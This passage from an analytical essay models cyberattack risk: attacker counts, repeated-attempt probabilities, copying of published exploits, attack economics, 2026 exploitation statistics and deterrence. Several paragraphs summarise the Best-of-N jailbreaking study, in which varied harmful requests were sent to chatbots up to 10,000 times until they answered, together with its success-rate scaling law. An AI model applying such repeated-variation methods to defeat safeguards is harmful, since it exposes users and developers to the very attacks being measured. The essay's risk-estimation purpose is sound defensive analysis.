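The number of successful attacks depends mostly on how many people are able to try. Novices are much less likely than experts to want to attack and much less likely to succeed, but there are 10,000 times as many of them, so they carry out 25 times as many successful attacks. An analyst who looked only at their 0.5% success rate would have ignored them.

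The ranking reverses once harm per success is included, because the experts choose richer targets and know what to do once they are in. It would flip back if the average novice break-in cost more than $400,000. That could happen if the novices' agents became able to find and encrypt a firm's backups, even if no one else took up hacking.

Nobody knows these quantities precisely. If estimates of the first four could each be three times too high or too low, and the errors are unrelated, their product is uncertain by a factor of about nine. If all the errors go the same way, it could be wrong by a factor of 81. This may well happen here, because a good tool affects all four at once. It lets more people try, tempts some who wouldn't have bothered, makes each attempt quicker and raises the success rate. An analyst who responds to a new tool by doubling only the number of attackers will double the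 estimate, but if all four quantities have doubled, the true figure is 16 times the old one.

### The chance of at least one success

Sometimes a single success is enough. The person who attacked Cline needed only one working credential to reach thousands of computers. If every attempt has the same chance p of working, and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

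1 − (1 − p)^N

Here (1 − p) is the chance that one attempt fails, and (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N attempts fail. Gray Swan's participants got past the most resistant agent in 0.5% of attempts. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is about 39% after 100 attempts, passes 50% at the 139th, and reaches about 99% after 1,000.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Attackers learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to work, but defenders who notice a failure may change a password and make later attempts harder. A thousand people who paste the same blocked prompt into the same model will probably all fail. Targets also differ in how well they are protected. Suppose half of all attempts succeed against one company in 100, while attempts on the other 99 always fail. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but an attacker who picks one company at random and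 tries 1,000 times has only a 1% chance of getting in, rather than the 99% chance they would have if each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success.

Differences between companies matter less for the expected number of successes. If the average success rate is 0.5%, a thousand attempts spread over the companies produce five successes on average, just as they would if every company were equally weak. An analyst can therefore use the average rate to estimate total losses, but not the chance that a particular company will withstand the attempts.

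In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues measured how success rose with repeated attempts on that year's leading models. Their program sent each of 159 harmful requests up to 10,000 times, with small random changes, stopping when the model answered. They checked the apparent successes by hand and counted partial answers as successes. The table compares their results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the formula's predictions, based on the success rate of a single, unaltered request.

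| Attempts per request | Predicted if every attempt had a 0.6% chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 45% | 41% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 78% |

The prediction is close at 100 attempts, though partly by luck, since altered requests may not succeed at the same rate as plain ones. At 10,000 attempts, it is much too high. Some requests got an answer early, but about a fifth never got one, much like the 99 well-protected companies.

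Hughes and colleagues found that another formula fitted better: −log(success rate) = a × N^(−b), where a and b depend on the model. With the Claude figures, each tenfold increase in attempts nearly halves −log(success rate), so the success rate keeps rising but more and more slowly. By fitting the formula to the first 1,000 attempts, the researchers predicted the results of text attacks at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. A developer could use the same approach to estimate what a patient attacker would achieve without running the whole attack.

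The study also shows that a single attempt can mislead. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused all 159 plain requests, so a tester who asked once would have reported a success rate of zero. After 10,000 variations of each, half of the requests had worked. Developers have long since replaced these models, and a company that monitors its users should notice thousands of versions of one forbidden request. But a low success rate still means little unless the tester states how many attempts an attacker could make.

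### When one attacker shares a method

The formula for expected attacks assumes that attackers work alone, but one attacker's success can raise everyone else's success rate until someone fixes the flaw.

Suppose people make 200 attempts a day to attack a system, and 0.5% of them succeed, or one a day. Then somebody publishes a method that raises everyone's success rate to 20%. That rate is realistic for some jailbreaks, since prompts that had worked once for Hughes and colleagues worked again about 20% of the time. When the owner fixes the flaw, the rate returns to 0.5%.

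| How long the shared method works | Successes in 90 days |
|---|---|
| Nobody shares a method | 90 |
| 2 days | 168 |
| 30 days | 1,260 |
| 90 days | 3,600 |

The number of additional successes equals the attempts per day, times the increase in the success rate, times the days until the fix. If the owner takes 90 days to respond, 97% of the successes wouldn't have happened without the person who published the method, even though that person may have succeeded only once. The average attacker's skill hardly affects this result. The table also assumes that publication attracts no new attackers, which was badly wrong for the car-theft videos.

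Attackers copy published methods quickly. In February 2026, a flaw that an AI agent had found in BeyondTrust's software became public. Greig (2026) reports in The Record that Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days and five more within seven. *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026) reports the security company's finding that, among exploited flaws that had public attack code, attackers hit 91% within 48 hours. That figure leaves out flaws that nobody exploited, so it doesn't measure how often published code leads to an attack.

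*OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes how VulnCheck watched attackers use flaws it had published in OpenEMR, free software for medical records. The company published the flaws on 8 November and put deliberately vulnerable copies of the program online. The first attacks arrived the next day. Over 23 days the copies recorded more than 1,000 attacks from only 12 internet addresses. One person can use several addresses and several people can share one, so the number of attackers is unclear, but it was probably much closer to 12 than to 1,000. Counting each attack as a different person would greatly overestimate how many people were trying.

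Many publicly shared exploits don't work. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August. They most often rejected projects on the code-sharing site GitHub for containing no attack code, and fake code written by AI had become common for well-known flaws. Fake and broken exploits protect systems from novices who can't tell them from working ones, but probably not for long, since an AI agent can run the code, see that it fails and write its own.

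### Attacks that don't pay

Many attacks are possible, yet most internet users aren't victims in any given year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) tries to explain why. A criminal who attacks a million people at once can't study each one's weakest point, and has to choose a method that makes money on average across all of them. Security specialists often assume that a system is only as strong as its weakest link, because an attacker will find and use it, which is sensible when the attacker is determined to rob one particular bank.

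*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* gives the example of a bank customer whose password is their dog's name. Anyone who learns the name can open the account, but a criminal who wanted to use this method widely would have to find out the names of a million people's dogs. According to the paper, this would cost far more than the information is worth, so the criminal would go bankrupt even though the attack works on some people.

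Invented figures show how the argument depends on cost. Suppose a criminal gets into one account worth $2,000 for every 10,000 names, and researching each name takes $2 of somebody's time. A million names cost $2 million and bring in $200,000. If an AI can do the research for three cents a person, about what the German phishing researchers paid per email, the cost drops to $30,000 and the criminal makes $170,000. The attack becomes profitable even though the customers' passwords are no weaker than before.

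In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley drew a similar distinction between attacks that take almost the same effort however many people they reach and attacks that take extra effort for each victim. Criminals who use the second kind have to concentrate on people who are visibly richer than average. AI may turn some of these targeted attacks into mass attacks, as in the earlier example of believable scam emails.

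The argument covers only people who attack for money. It doesn't cover the hacktivists who changed settings at water plants to get attention, or the builders of Stuxnet, who had a government's budget, because neither group needed to make a profit. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, accepts that defending against every possible attack is still appropriate where security matters most, but objects to applying that standard to ordinary cybercrime.

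### Recorded and exploited flaws in 2026

AI has greatly increased the number of known software flaws, which allows a rough test of the argument. If a shortage of usable flaws had been holding attackers back, the number they exploit should have risen just as fast.

*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the number of flaws recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 in November. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another tally, CVE.ICU, stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. According to VulnCheck, the share of flaws that attackers exploit has held steady at 1.4%, or 1,363 so far this year.

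If the number of recorded flaws doubled and the same share were exploited, the number of exploited flaws would also double. The actual increase has been a little smaller. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of exploited ones in 2025, equal to 1.8% of the flaws recorded that year. This year's count is already 54% higher, with about seven weeks left. At this year's average pace, it would reach about 1,570 by the end of December, 1.8 times the 2025 figure, so the share of flaws exploited has fallen.

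Other counts also show exploited flaws increasing more slowly than recorded ones, although they cover different periods and use different lists.

| Count | Recorded flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 against the previous half-year | +45% | +10% |
| Cisco Talos, year on year to October 2026 | +105% | +37% |
| Google, 2026 to August | +113% from January to August | +71% in the monthly average against 2025 |
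| VulnCheck and CVE.ICU, 2026 to mid-November against all of 2025 | +103% | +54% |

Dontje (2026), in *There's only so much code*, reports the figures from Talos, Cisco's security research group, and adds that attackers exploited only three of the 975 flaws that Microsoft announced in September. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google's monthly average of exploited flaws rose from 10.5 in 2025 to 18 in 2026, while the average for flaws exploited before the manufacturer knew about them rose only from eight to 11. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) attributes the overall increase mainly to attackers who quickly exploit flaws that are already public. Attackers therefore seem to be getting more out of using AI to copy attacks than to discover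 them.

Florêncio and Herley were right that attackers leave most opportunities unused. In 2025, researchers and others published attack code for more than 10,000 of that year's new flaws, but attackers exploited only 422 of the new flaws by year's end, according to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*. Even if all 422 had public code, attackers used only about 4% of the flaws with public code.

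The trend is less reassuring than the share. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year and concluded that the effect of AI had been "real but modest". Attackers had exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025. Of 1,061 flaws that AI had helped to find, they had exploited 14, or 1.3%. But if VulnCheck counted 495 by the end of June and 1,363 by mid-November, the monthly pace more than doubled, from 83 to over 190. Better detection could explain part of the increase. Garrity had warned that it was too early to tell whether exploitation would catch up, since attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication.

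These figures are also a poor measure of what novices do. A list of exploited flaws counts each flaw once, whether one spy used it or 10,000 beginners did. It leaves out attacks that use no software flaw, including phishing, jailbreaks and logging in with default passwords, which need the least skill. The share of recorded flaws that are exploited is unreliable too. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such statistics, omits it because the number of recorded flaws has grown partly through a change that lets more organisations issue catalogue numbers. The 1.4% figure helps a company decide which flaws to fix first, but it doesn't show how many people are attacking.

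### Motive and the risk of getting caught

The share of people who want to attack is the hardest quantity to estimate, and it depends on how easy the attack is. Somebody with a slight grudge won't spend five years learning to break into computers, but might spend five minutes asking an agent to do it. By Florêncio and Herley's reasoning, thieves will eventually give up a method that loses money. But attackers who want revenge, attention or mass casualties don't need to make money, so an analyst can't assume that an unprofitable attack won't happen.

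Fear of punishment keeps some people from trying, and the police or a victim's security staff stop some of the others. Novices are probably easier to catch because they tend not to know what traces they leave. Those who attack for fame may also identify themselves, as Lapsus$ did by boasting of a theft still in progress.

Suppose that each attempt gives the authorities a 2% chance of permanently stopping a novice but only a 0.1% chance of stopping an expert. The novice gets 50 attempts on average and the expert 1,000. With the success rates from the earlier example, the average novice succeeds 0.25 times before being stopped and the average expert 400 times. About four in five novices never succeed. For a business that suffers many small attacks, catching clumsy attackers early is therefore an effective defence, and much cheaper than making every system expert-proof.

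Arresting attackers works less well against a large crowd. The 5,000 willing novices in the example would still succeed about 1,250 times before the authorities had stopped them all, and new ones would keep arriving. If a successful novice shared a method, arresting that person wouldn't stop others from using it. An arrest also comes too late if a single success is catastrophic.

The 2% may be too optimistic for many attackers. Police can do little about somebody in a country that won't cooperate. Deterrence also requires people to think about the consequences. Arion Kurtaj stole Rockstar's game while on bail, and the teenagers filmed themselves in the cars they had stolen. An AI agent could lower the odds of being caught by using stealthier methods than a novice would know, or raise them by setting off alarms at organisations the novice never meant to attack.

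### What to report instead of a skill score

An evaluator who writes only "low skill" or "expert" leaves readers to guess most of the inputs to the risk calculation. Giving five separate quantities would be more useful. This table lists them for the hypothetical hotel lock, before and after the expert publishes the program, and for a jailbreak of a well-defended chatbot.

| | Hotel lock, before publication | Hotel lock, after publication | Chatbot jailbreak |
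|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to find | Eleven weeks of an expert's time | Already paid | About seven hours of an expert's time |
| Cost to copy | Nobody can yet | An afternoon and a laptop | A minute, once someone shares the prompt |
| Who can reach the system | Anyone who can stand at a guest's door | The same | Anyone with an account |
| Harm per success | The contents of a room | The same | Anything from nothing to a serious attack |
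| Time to fix | Months or years | The same | Days or weeks after the developer learns of it |

The effort needed to find an attack indicates how soon somebody is likely to discover it. The effort needed to copy it and the number of people who can reach the system together determine how many people can try it afterwards, and how often. The time to fix limits how long they can keep going. A skill score covers at most the effort to find the attack and the effort to copy it. In the hotel example, the Common Criteria total falls from 24 to 1 when the program comes out, but it doesn't account for the limit on how many thieves can get into the hotel to try each door.

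American federal agencies already use something similar for software flaws. Under a directive that CISA issued in June, they ask four questions, none of which concerns the attacker's training: whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are known to be using the flaw, whether they can fully automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. As Cornelißen explains, the answers set the deadline for a fix, and in the worst case the agency has three days and must also check whether somebody has already broken in.

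The right deadline depends on how fast attackers move, and the evidence varies widely. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a much faster pace from the security company Rapid7. The two findings can't be about the same set of flaws. An owner should plan for the faster pace if the system faces the internet and a working exploit is public, because attackers can then copy the exploit with almost no effort.

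None of the five quantities measures motive. An evaluator has no good way to know how many people want to attack a product, but can show how the result changes if one person in a thousand does, or one in a million. If the risk is acceptable only at one in a million, whoever approves the product should know that. The evaluator should also record the date and the most capable AI used in the tests, because a new model can make attacks easier to find or copy even if the product hasn't changed.
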